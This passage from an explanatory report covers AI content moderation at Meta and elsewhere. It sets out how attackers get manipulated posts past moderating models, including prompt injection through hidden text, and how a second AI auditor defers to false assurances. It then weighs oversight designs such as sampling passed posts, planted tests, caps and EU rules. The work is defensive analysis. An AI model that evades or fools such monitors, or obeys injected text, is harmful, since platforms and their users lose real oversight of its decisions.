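These employees had seen colleagues lose their jobs, so they may have judged the new systems harshly. But their complaint is partly about what happens after a mistake, which Meta's accuracy figures don't measure. An AI system could make 13% fewer mistakes and still leave more people wrongly banned at any given time if each correction took twice as long.

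Outside counts are consistent with the complaints but are weaker evidence. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, more than six times the monthly rate. Some of the rise could be because more people know about the group, and a takedown isn't necessarily a mistake.

The models' training data included past appeal decisions by the human reviewers they are replacing, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. A wrong decision on appeal could therefore teach a model to repeat the error, much as a router can learn from its own bad choices. As people review fewer cases, Meta will also have fewer new human decisions to correct the models with. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, so accuracy figures for one model may soon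 describe a system Meta no longer uses.

### Why an average error rate doesn't measure resistance to attack

Meta could be right about the 13% even if its models were extremely easy to manipulate. Overall error is a weighted average,

average error = (1 − q) × (error on ordinary posts) + q × (error on manipulated posts),

where q is the share of posts that someone has built to mislead a model. The table uses imaginary error rates, except that the 80% is close to the attack success rate in Jian and colleagues' tests of leading models.

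| | Ordinary posts | Manipulated posts | Average if 1% are manipulated | Average if 10% are manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 10% | 15% | 10.05% | 10.5% |
| Language model | 8% | 80% | 8.72% | 15.2% |

The language model gets four out of five manipulated posts wrong. When 1% of posts are manipulated, it still makes 13% fewer mistakes overall than people, as in Meta's tests. When the share rises to 10%, the same model makes 45% more mistakes than people.

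People might do worse on disguised posts than the 15% in this example. Meta also argues that AI is well suited to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders constantly change their tactics, because a model can adapt faster than thousands of reviewers can learn a new rule. To support that argument, Meta would need to publish results from tests in which attackers respond to the model's decisions, rather than an average over ordinary traffic.

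A single model's mistakes are also easier to repeat. Suppose a scammer sends 1,000 copies of an advert to reviewers who each have a 15% chance of missing it. About 150 copies get through. A model that makes the wrong decision on that wording may pass nearly all 1,000. If the model misses 15% of all scam wordings, its average error rate is the same as the reviewers', but the scammer can test several wordings and send only one that works. Reviewers also make some of the same mistakes as each other because they follow the same guidelines, but their decisions are unlikely to match as closely as those from repeated runs of one model.

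Averages also tend to ignore how much each mistake matters. If Meta's average counts every decision equally, wrongly suspending the No Kings account during a national protest counts no more than wrongly suspending an account that nobody reads. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that Wallace cites, found in October 2026 that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated and crowdsourced systems work or how they test them. It called relying on such systems as the main form of oversight in a fast-moving election "an untested proposition".

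## Experiments on people who check AI decisions

Platforms that rely on AI usually promise that people will check important decisions, and some laws require it. What a reviewer can catch depends first on what reaches them:

share of violations caught = (share that reach a reviewer) × (share of those that the reviewer recognises).

If attackers get 80% of their posts past a moderating model, and reviewers see only what the model flags, even perfect reviewers will catch no more than 20%.

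Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) defines the two errors that researchers distinguish. An error of commission means following wrong advice, for example by deleting a harmless post because the model flagged it. An error of omission means missing a problem that the machine didn't flag. In medical experiments, the person usually sees the whole image and could find a tumour that the software didn't mark. A human moderator may never see a post that evaded the model, unless a user reports it or the platform samples posts that the model passed. Experiments therefore probably overstate how often moderators would catch posts that evade the model.

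### Ten tables and an unreliable AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online crowd workers check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. A figure "according to the AI" for a particular year and type of emission appeared above each table, and the person had to say whether it was correct. The researchers prepared the figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong. They randomly varied three conditions and measured performance on the last seven tables.

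| What varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Whether people who rejected a figure had to supply the right one | When they had to, they accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones |
| Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
| Whether the most accurate 10% earned a bonus of £0.75 | No meaningful effect |

Having to supply corrections made people more reluctant to overrule the AI but no less accurate overall. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. The reluctance could still help an attacker. If a platform lets reviewers agree with the model in one click but requires a written reason to overrule it, more of the wrong verdicts the attacker causes will probably stand. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the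 AI's answers and another correct them.

Neither accuracy score is impressive, because four of the last seven figures were wrong and someone who rejected all seven without looking would have scored 57%. People caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules on which emissions count. Deciding whether a post breaks a complicated policy is more like that last task.

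People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but they could only measure attitudes, not assign them, so sceptics may have done better for some other reason. They also had attitude scores for only 1,230 participants, fewer than half. The rest performed much like the people who favoured AI.

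The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's suggested figures, so it shows how people's responses changed with the conditions but not how much the figures improved or worsened them.

### Why studies disagree about automation bias

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, though one study appears twice among the nine.

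Five of the studies that found the bias used crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant expertise but gave them work unlike their own. The few that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the bias could come from participants who had no reason to check the AI's advice properly.

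That is encouraging for professional moderators, who know the rules and are responsible for their decisions. But moderators search through text and images all day, and Ziadeh and Knoche also report that this work is tiring and that tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted.

### Tests with professional moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested 25 experienced Snapchat moderators. Each judged 2,400 posts in three sets of 800. One set had no explanations, one showed the rule each post supposedly broke, and one highlighted and labelled the offending words, for instance as the target of an attack. In every set, 10% of the posts were harmless and another 10% were hateful posts reserved for wrong explanations.

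The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Highlighting saved 1.34 seconds, but showing the rule did not save any time. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed their accuracy, even on harmless posts presented as violations. The moderators judged harmless posts about 2,000 times in each condition, so a large effect would probably have been noticeable. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had read the general rules only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored them.

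This is fairly good evidence that experienced moderators don't simply follow a wrong flag. The researchers never presented a hateful post as harmless, so we can infer little about whether moderators would catch one that the AI had missed. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites less reassuring earlier work, in which human moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions.

The Snapchat moderators may also have had more time per decision than many other moderators. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes make thousands of decisions in a shift. An eight-hour shift without breaks allows about 1,600 decisions at 18 seconds each, while a moderator who makes 3,000 in that time has less than 10 seconds for each.

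Seeing a headline more than once can also make professional moderators more likely to believe it. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, showed COVID-19 headlines to 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, and asked how interesting the headlines were. The moderators later rated 48.5% of these headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of new ones. The increase was similar for true and false headlines. In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, asking them to judge a headline's accuracy when they first saw it prevented the increase for false headlines.

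An attacker could try to exploit this by flooding a review queue with copies of one false claim. But a single earlier exposure had a small effect, and the moderators were rating headlines, not deciding whether to remove them.

### Rare violations are easier to miss

About 90% of the posts in the Snapchat experiment broke the rules, but a reviewer who checks a random sample of posts that a model has passed would see very few violations. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

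Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session.

| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
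|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in normal work, so those cancers were visible.

Rarity can have two effects. It can reduce sensitivity, which is how well people tell targets from other items, or it can make people demand more evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, separates the two:

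sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, and a higher criterion means that people demand more evidence. For the radiologists' averages, the criterion is −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in normal work. Sensitivity also falls, from 1.79 to 1.37, so some of the extra misses may come from differences other than rarity between a busy clinic and a laboratory session.

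*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a broader analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, attributes the effect mainly to the criterion. People demanded much more evidence when targets were rare, but their sensitivity didn't change significantly. Professionals showed no significant advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. Lapses of attention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to them.

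A radiologist looks for something hidden in an image, whereas a moderator often sees the whole post and has to decide which category it belongs to. This difference could affect the errors moderators make. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people who got no feedback stretched a category to include more cases as it became rarer, the opposite of the usual low-prevalence effect. Feedback after each answer brought the usual effect back. Reviewers who rarely learn whether they were right might therefore flag too many borderline posts and still overlook a disguised message that they have to search for.

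The violations that reviewers look for could be rare. On the imaginary platform described earlier, attackers cut the classifier's detection rate to 20%, and 8,000 of the nearly 10 million posts it passed were violations. A random sample of 10,000 passed posts would contain about eight violations. Checking the sample at the Snapchat moderators' speed would take 50 hours, and a reviewer who missed 30% of violations would find five or six. If the same reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts, they would also raise about 100 false alarms.

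### Remedies and what they cost in time

One remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Forming a view first can help people use the AI more appropriately and decide more accurately.

How long judging first takes depends on how often people then reconsider. Suppose a reviewer spends 18.14 seconds judging a post unaided, disagrees with the model in 20% of cases, and spends another 10 seconds on each of those. The average is 20.1 seconds per post. The Snapchat moderators needed about 16.8 seconds when they saw highlighted text from the start, so judging first would take about 20% longer. The platform would also lose some of the benefit of correct highlighting, at least during the first judgement.

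Judging first protects against a misleading verdict, but violations stay rare unless known examples are added. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. In one condition, they added 50 displays, all with a T, to the 250 real ones and told people where the T was after each added display. In another, they grouped 50 extra displays into one block, half of them with a T. Both methods helped people find more of the rare targets, with false alarms below 2.2%. People took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no target, and they also spent time on the extra displays and the three seconds of feedback after each.

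However, the examples have to resemble the real targets. When people searched for both the letters T and O, they improved more on the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. Eye tracking suggested that the examples drew attention to items with similar features and didn't make the search more thorough. Adding past examples of disguised content to a platform's review queue may therefore help reviewers find more of the same kind but do little to help them find content disguised in a new way.

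Adding test cases to reviewers' work may be no better than having a second person check each item. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to breast screening didn't improve detection over having two people read each image.

Many simpler remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues list forced delays before answering, video recording, and showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also raised false alarms, which would be a particular problem in a sample that is almost entirely harmless.

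### Using a second AI as the reviewer

Unlike human reviewers, a second AI doesn't get tired, and it could read far more of the posts that the first AI passed. If it judges each post separately, a long run of harmless posts shouldn't change its threshold. But it may defer to the first AI's verdict, much as people do.

Liu and Gao measured this with language models that audit computer code. They gave the models C and C++ functions and notes describing another analysis tool's output. Some notes were true, while others contained a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. The researchers compared true and false notes about the same operations in the same functions, so they could isolate the effect of a false claim.

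| Model | Vulnerable functions caught, true notes → false assurances | Repaired functions cleared, true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| DeepSeek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| Qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

The DeepSeek-V4-Pro figures come from fewer than 30 functions per comparison, so they are less certain. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 models.

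DeepSeek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could usually identify a false assurance, but often didn't verify the claim unless asked. Being told that a check is missing gives a model more reason to search for it than being told that it is present.

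Evasion produces the same kind of assurance. If a platform tells its second model that the first one rated a post safe, the second may examine the post less carefully. This pattern may not hold for all content, since fabricated reviewer comments pushed most of the models in Lu and colleagues' experiment more strongly towards "hateful". A model can check whether a line of code exists, but its judgement of whether a post is hateful often depends on how it interprets the policy.

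Better instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the original functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, a gain that could have been chance. People do better when they judge before seeing the notes, but having the model do the same added only about five percentage points in development tests with false assurances.

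Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One call to the model compared every claim in the notes with the code. The auditing call then received a list of the claims that the code contradicted. In a test on new functions, this raised DeepSeek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, with no loss when the notes were true. Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The method doubles the number of calls, although the checking call is short.

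A platform can avoid this kind of deference more cheaply by not showing the second model the first one's verdict. Hiding the verdict wouldn't help with mistakes that both models make on their own. For example, a second model that shared GPT-4o's weakness to the formatting Yang and colleagues tested would also pass nearly all the posts formatted that way, but a person who saw them would probably catch most of them.

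## Oversight designs that limit the damage

Attackers have beaten every kind of model described so far at least some of the time, so the damage depends a lot on what the rest of the system does with a wrong verdict and how soon someone notices. Controlled trials of safeguards that limit this damage are rare, and the case for many of them rests on simple arithmetic and on past accidents that they would have made less harmful.

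### When the model gives no verdict

A moderating model that should answer "safe" or "violation" sometimes refuses, runs out of time or returns half a sentence. The software around it therefore needs a third outcome, "no verdict", for anything other than an exact and complete answer. Software that only looks for the word "safe" would approve a post if the model wrote "I can't tell whether this is safe".

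If a model returns no verdict on an item, the item should go to a check that the same trick is unlikely to stop. Asking the same model again will often produce the same failure at twice the cost. Signature matching still works on a script whose comments mention nuclear weapons, and a person can ignore a request to count to a million. Escalating these items would limit the damage from attacks like the one ESET found in Ukraine, and from inputs that are too long, like many of the web pages in the tests by Khodayari and colleagues.

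Escalating the posts a model fails on to human reviewers takes little work unless attackers cause many failures. If a platform receives 10 million posts a day and its model fails on 0.01% of them, reviewers who take 18 seconds per post can clear the 1,000 failures in about five hours. Attackers who make the model fail on 50,000 posts create 250 hours of work. The platform can cap each account's share of the review queue. It can also use the number of failures as an alarm, since a jump from 1,000 to 1,500 in a day would be hard to explain by chance.

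### Failing open or closed

While an item waits for another check, the platform has to either show it or hold it back. Let p be the chance that an item with no verdict is harmful. Failing closed is better when

p × (harm of passing a harmful item) > (1 − p) × (harm of delaying a harmless one).

If showing a harmful post does 20 times as much damage as delaying a harmless one, the platform should hold a post back when p, the probability that it is harmful, is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. For an email attachment that could do 10,000 times as much damage as a delay, the threshold is about 0.01%.

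The value of p depends on why the model failed. On a platform where 0.1% of posts break the rules, p is 0.1% if the model crashes and gives no verdict on anything. That is well below 4.8%, so the platform should fail open. Suppose that on an ordinary day the model fails on 1,000 posts, of which about one is a violation. If attackers then make it fail on another 500 posts, all violations, p rises to 501 ÷ 1,500, or 33%, and the platform should fail closed. The platform could therefore sensibly let posts through during a general outage and hold them when the model fails only on particular posts.

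Attackers who knew this would have a reason to cause a general outage. A platform can weaken that incentive by publishing unchecked posts without recommending them, or by holding back only those from new accounts. If a system fails closed and its model reads the comments along with an advert, a rival could keep the advert off the site by adding a comment that stalls the model.

### Reversible steps before penalties

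A system can check a flag again before imposing a penalty. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the first stage of Anthropic's cascade can tolerate many false positives because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal. The probe in the final version flagged about 110 exchanges for every one that the whole system marked for refusal.

A platform can also limit the damage by starting with measures that are easy to undo. It might stop recommending a flagged post, or pause an account's uploads, and remove the post or suspend the account only when it has more evidence. The penalty should also restrict only the behavior that the evidence concerns. If Meta's second explanation of the No Kings suspension is right, the evidence concerned how fast an account was reading, so Meta's software could have slowed the reading and left the coalition's posts visible.

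To reverse an action quickly, a platform needs a record of what caused it. If every removal, strike and suspension is linked to the verdict or list entry behind it, staff who delete a wrong entry can undo all its effects together. Otherwise they have to search for the effects one by one, and some users will stay suspended for posts the platform has already restored.

This caution means more people see harmful posts while the platform gathers evidence. A reversible measure can still do lasting harm, since restoring a campaign's page doesn't make up for the 90 minutes it was missing during a rally. Users may also take longer to notice that a platform has stopped recommending their posts than that it has removed them, which makes mistakes easier to overlook.

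### Caps on automatic actions

A cap limits how many times software can act on one rule or list entry in an hour without a person's approval. The most damage a wrong entry can do before someone looks is then

cap per hour × hours until someone looks.

The wrong match-list entry in the earlier example matched 2,000 old copies, and an uncapped scan could delete them all within minutes. With a cap of 100 deletions an hour and a reviewer who looks within three hours, the scan would delete at most 300. A cap takes effect without waiting for complaints, whereas Meta's appeals circuit breaker pauses enforcement only after users have lost posts and appealed.

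The same cap would be harmful if thousands of accounts were uploading a video of a killing. Platforms could set a very high cap for known child abuse images, where context hardly matters, and a low one for political cartoons. Once a cap is reached, they could temporarily hide further matches instead of letting them all through. A single cap for the whole platform would be a mistake, because attackers could reach it with decoys before posting the material they wanted to protect.

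### Checks that use different evidence

A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A model from another company may still make those mistakes, so it helps to vary what the checks examine. One model could read a post's text while another examines an image of the post as readers see it. A third check could ignore the content and look up where any links lead.

Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence for this when they combined their probe with the separate text classifier. The two appeared to pick up complementary signals, and together they protected better than either did alone. The analysis used recorded jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how well the pair would work against an attacker who adapts to both.

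A more independent second check could let far fewer violations through. In the earlier two-layer example, the first model missed 5% of 10,000 violations and the second missed 40% of those, so 200 got through. If the second check missed only 10% of those, 50 would get through. However, a second check can also add false positives. Two checks that each wrongly flag a different 1% of harmless posts will together flag 2%, which is a good reason to let a single flag trigger a review but not a removal.

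Patterns across accounts can also reveal an attack. The attacker in the experiment by Jian and colleagues needed 300 posts for one cluster. If 100 accounts sent three posts each, no single account would look unusual. But if all 300 posts advertised the same gambling site, software that counted posts by link could flag the pattern after the first few dozen.

Such checks need more data about users, which reduces privacy, and they can flag innocent people. Students on one campus network may look like a coordinated group, and so may fans who share the same ticket link. Attackers could also frame a rival by advertising its shop from hundreds of obviously fake accounts until the platform banned its link. A suspicious pattern should therefore trigger an investigation, not an automatic penalty.

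### Keeping instructions apart from the material

In Akdemir and Levy's CV experiments, the best defence against prompt injection was to put tags around the untrusted text and add repeated, specific warnings, though this carried some risk of unfairness to honest applicants. A platform could do the same with users' posts and profiles.

Most injections on the web are hidden, so removing text that readers can't see is a useful additional safeguard that takes little effort. It has to be done carefully, because websites also hide picture descriptions that screen-reading software reads aloud to blind users. Deleting all hidden text would leave those descriptions unchecked, and people could use them to hide content from moderation.

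The platform can also restrict what the model can do. For example, the model might only be able to return "safe", "violation" or "no verdict", and software would then act on that label according to fixed rules. An attacker may still cause the model to return the wrong label, but no instruction in a post can make it delete an account or reset a password. This restriction would be hard to apply to an assistant like Meta's, which needs to reset passwords, but the software could require proof of identity that the model cannot waive.

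### Sampling what the model passed

None of this helps when the model misses a violation and nobody notices. To estimate how many violations the model misses, a platform has to take a random sample of the posts the model passed and have people judge them without seeing the model's decision.

If 0.1% of passed posts are violations, a sample of 20,000 will contain about 20. If attackers find a method that doubles the rate to 0.2%, the sample will contain about 40. At the old rate, chance alone would produce 40 or more in only about one sample in 19,000, so the platform could be confident that something had changed. An alarm set at 30 violations would catch the doubling about 96% of the time and would go off in about one sample in 46 when the rate had not changed.

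A sample is less informative where violations are rarer. On the platform imagined earlier, the classifier normally missed 500 violations among the almost 10 million posts it passed. A sample of 20,000 of those posts would contain about one missed violation on a normal day and about 16 if detection fell to 20%. That drop would be obvious, but smaller attacks could go unnoticed for weeks.

Those calculations assume perfect reviewers. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of harmless posts. They would flag about 14 real violations and 200 harmless posts before the attack, and about 28 real violations and 200 harmless posts after it. The total would rise from 214 to 228, which could easily be chance. A careful second review of every flagged post would remove the false alarms and make the rise from 14 to 28 clear again. At two minutes each, 214 posts would take about seven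 hours, compared with 100 hours for the first review.

The operator needs to track both missed violations and correct flags to tell whether attackers are evading the model or people are just posting more violations. If people post twice as many violations and the model still catches the same share, both numbers double, whereas evasion raises the number of misses and lowers the number of correct flags.

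### How YouTube samples views

YouTube publishes an estimate of this kind, called the violative view rate, which is the percentage of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes how the company produces it:

1. A classifier gives each video a score between 0 and 1. Higher scores mean a greater chance of a violation.
2. Software sorts views into five groups: four ranges of scores, and one for videos with no score, such as very recent uploads.
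3. Every day, the software draws a random sample of views from each group, thousands in total.
4. Trained people judge the sampled videos.
5. YouTube combines the groups' results, giving each group a weight that matches its share of all views.

Dividing the views into groups makes the estimate more precise because YouTube can sample more heavily where violations are common. In Barnett's hypothetical example of a day with 4,000 sampled views and a true rate of 0.2%, the typical error (one standard deviation) was 0.054 percentage points. Without the groups, YouTube would need about 6,800 views for the same precision. Even with them, a rise from 0.2% to 0.25% would be too small to distinguish from sampling error on any one day and would take about ten days to become clear.

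YouTube samples videos less heavily when its classifier scores them as low risk, but a video that fools the classifier can still be sampled. In Barnett's example, the lowest-risk group has 80% of views and gets about half the sample, and the weighting corrects for the lighter sampling. YouTube also adjusts the size of each group's sample every day, using violation rates from the previous 90 days. Barnett suggested considering 30 days instead, because a long average can be slow to reflect a sudden change.

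From early 2020 to early 2021 the published rate stayed between 0.17% and 0.20%, with a margin of error of 0.015 percentage points or less. That margin covers only sampling error. If reviewers missed 30% of violations, a published rate of 0.18% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.26%. Google commissioned and paid for Barnett's assessment. Barnett had no access to the underlying data and didn't evaluate the reviewers' accuracy.

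The measure can also miss some kinds of manipulation. Google's *Transparency Report* notes that the measure excludes spam, which people have been disguising for decades. Because YouTube counts views, a scam video that reaches only 50 well-chosen victims hardly affects the rate. A company worried about targeted fraud would also need a sample that gives rarely viewed posts more weight.

### Planting posts with known answers

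Operators can also test a working system by planting posts with known correct labels in its traffic. A model that catches 95% of violations will miss about 10 of 200 planted ones, but about 40 if its detection rate drops to 80%. No one has to review thousands of posts to detect the drop, so the platform can repeat the test every hour.

A small test detects only large changes. If a system catches 95% of planted posts, it will usually miss between 4 and 16 out of 200, with the variation due to chance alone. A drop to 92% would raise the expected number of misses to 16, which could look normal. With 2,000 planted posts, the same drop would raise the expected number from 100 to 160, which would be unmistakable.

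The more serious limitation of planted posts is that testers can plant only attacks they already know about. A test built from existing attacks would have given RerouteGuard a near-perfect score. Zhang and colleagues found its weakness only by letting attackers with full access adapt to it. Planted posts and random samples are therefore most useful together.

| | Planted tests unchanged | More planted posts missed |
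|---|---|---|
| **Random sample unchanged** | No large change, though a small new attack is possible | The model has a weakness that few people are exploiting yet |
| **More violations in the random sample** | A new kind of attack, or more violations overall | The model has got worse at catching known kinds of violation |

Harmless test posts are just as useful. Discord could have used test accounts to upload pictures of chessboards and checked a day later whether the accounts still worked. That would have revealed the false matches and also the bans that remained after staff had cleared the users, which a test of the reviewers' decisions alone would have missed.

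Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the threat was artificial. This measures screeners' performance and lets them see threats more often. A platform could similarly add known violations to its human review queue, although the laboratory results from Becker and colleagues suggest that this mostly helps people find violations that resemble the planted ones.

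A platform that plants test posts has to keep the harmful ones away from users and keep all of them out of its published statistics and training data. If it retrains the model on them, the model can learn those particular posts and keep scoring 95% while it gets worse at everything else.

### Successful appeals as an alarm

User appeals can reveal errors in the moderation system. A high rate of successful appeals about one picture suggests that the list entry or rule behind the removals is wrong, and the platform should correct that entry or rule as well as restore the individual posts.

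Detecting the pattern helps only if someone acts on it. The alert about the Colombian police cartoon went unanswered, and the Oversight Board couldn't establish whether Meta's engineers had told the staff who could have reviewed the entry. The Board recommended that frequent reversals immediately trigger a new review, and that Meta limit the time between identifying an entry for review and removing it.

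An alarm therefore needs someone responsible for it, a deadline and a default action if the deadline passes. For example, a platform might suspend an entry automatically when at least eight of the first ten appeals succeed. If appeals succeeded independently at the EU average rate of 30%, this would happen about 0.16% of the time. The default could depend on the list. Suspending an entry makes sense for a cartoon, but for suspected child abuse images the platform might keep blocking copies and have a specialist review the entry within an hour.

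Appeals are slow to reveal a small error. If users contest 1% of removals, an entry will remove about 1,000 posts before ten appeals arrive. Appeals from people whose posts were removed also can't reveal harmful posts that the model allowed. Some of those are found when a user reports a post, the platform leaves it up, and the user successfully contests that decision. Several such reversals involving similar posts would suggest that the model tends to miss that kind of content.

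### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act covers how online platforms handle appeals and report on automated moderation. The AI Act has rules on human oversight and resistance to attack, but the main ones don't apply yet.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals not decided solely by automated means | Online platforms, except most micro and small firms | In full since February 17, 2024 |
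| Reports on the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation | Online intermediary services, with a similar exception | In full since February 17, 2024, and in a common format for data from July 1, 2025 |
| Human oversight and robustness | High-risk AI in listed fields, such as employment | From December 2, 2027 |
| Human oversight and robustness | High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | From August 2, 2028 |

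The adopted text of the DSA, published by the Council of the European Union, gives users at least six months to appeal free of charge against removals, suspensions, reduced visibility and lost income. People who reported a post can also contest a decision to leave it up. "Appropriately qualified staff" must supervise appeals, and platforms must give reasons for their decisions. The text doesn't specify how long a person must spend on an appeal or whether they should judge it before seeing the model's recommendation. A company could arguably comply by having staff approve a model's recommendations, which risks automation bias.

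Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, which should normally decide within 90 days. That is much too long for someone who loses their account a week before an election. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees, but the decision isn't binding.

The right to appeal applies to services that store users' information and disseminate it to the public. A chatbot that talks with users privately doesn't seem to fit that definition, so users probably can't invoke this right when a safety router wrongly sends them to a weaker model.

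Each platform's report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of its automated moderation. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, found that early reports had inconsistent data, too little detail and no standard structure for comparing platforms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates that include fields for accuracy, precision and recall. Very large platforms must also give these figures for each official EU language.

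Recall is the most demanding of the three because, in its usual sense, it requires an estimate of the violations that the system missed. A platform can't calculate that from its flags, so it needs something like a random sample of the content it passed. The template has no separate accuracy figures for each policy or match list, so Meta can complete it without giving the error rates that the Oversight Board asked it to publish. It also doesn't require results under deliberate attack. A model that fails on most manipulated posts could still have high recall as long as such posts are rare.

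The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* says the first reports in the common format appeared in February 2026. Very large platforms report at least every six months and must have an independent audit at least once a year. Other services report yearly, with 2026 as their first full year in the new format. Vetted researchers can also apply for very large platforms' internal data, which could let them draw their own samples.

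The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields these rules cover. Software that screens job applications falls under employment, but ordinary moderation of posts isn't in any of the listed fields.

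As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to override the output or stop the system, and the article mentions automation bias. Article 15 requires the systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their output, including through data poisoning and inputs built to mislead them. White text in a CV would be an example. It also covers systems that keep learning in use, where biased outputs can feed back into later decisions, as they can with a router that retrains on its own records.

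Many CV screeners may be exempt from these duties for some time. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030.

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the European Parliament and Council, these safeguards can include content classifiers and must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. Providers must also correct misuse that people observe or report. This gives providers a fairly direct legal duty to make guard models withstand attack, but only for these two kinds of material.

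### More automation, or more people?

Having people check every automated restriction would reveal only the harmless posts that the software had restricted, not the harmful ones it had passed. Supporters of more automation can also point to the amount of work involved. Platforms recorded about 1.6 billion fully automated restrictions in the EU over 180 days. Checking each one for 18 seconds would take around 8 million hours, or about 8,000 people working full time over that period. Large companies could probably manage that between them.

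Reviewers could achieve more by spending the same time on posts that the system let through. Checking a daily sample of 20,000 such posts takes about 100 hours, or 13 eight-hour shifts, and can reveal an attack that checking flags would never find. Automation also spares people from looking at disturbing material all day. EFF accepts that benefit and says models could become more precise over time, but it points out that the people who label training data see similar material.

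For this case to work, the audits would need to use samples that the company can't choose, include attackers who adapt to the model, and happen often, since a yearly audit may describe a model that the company replaced months ago. Someone also needs the authority to switch the model off when the results are bad, because Meta's alert about the cartoon achieved nothing by itself.

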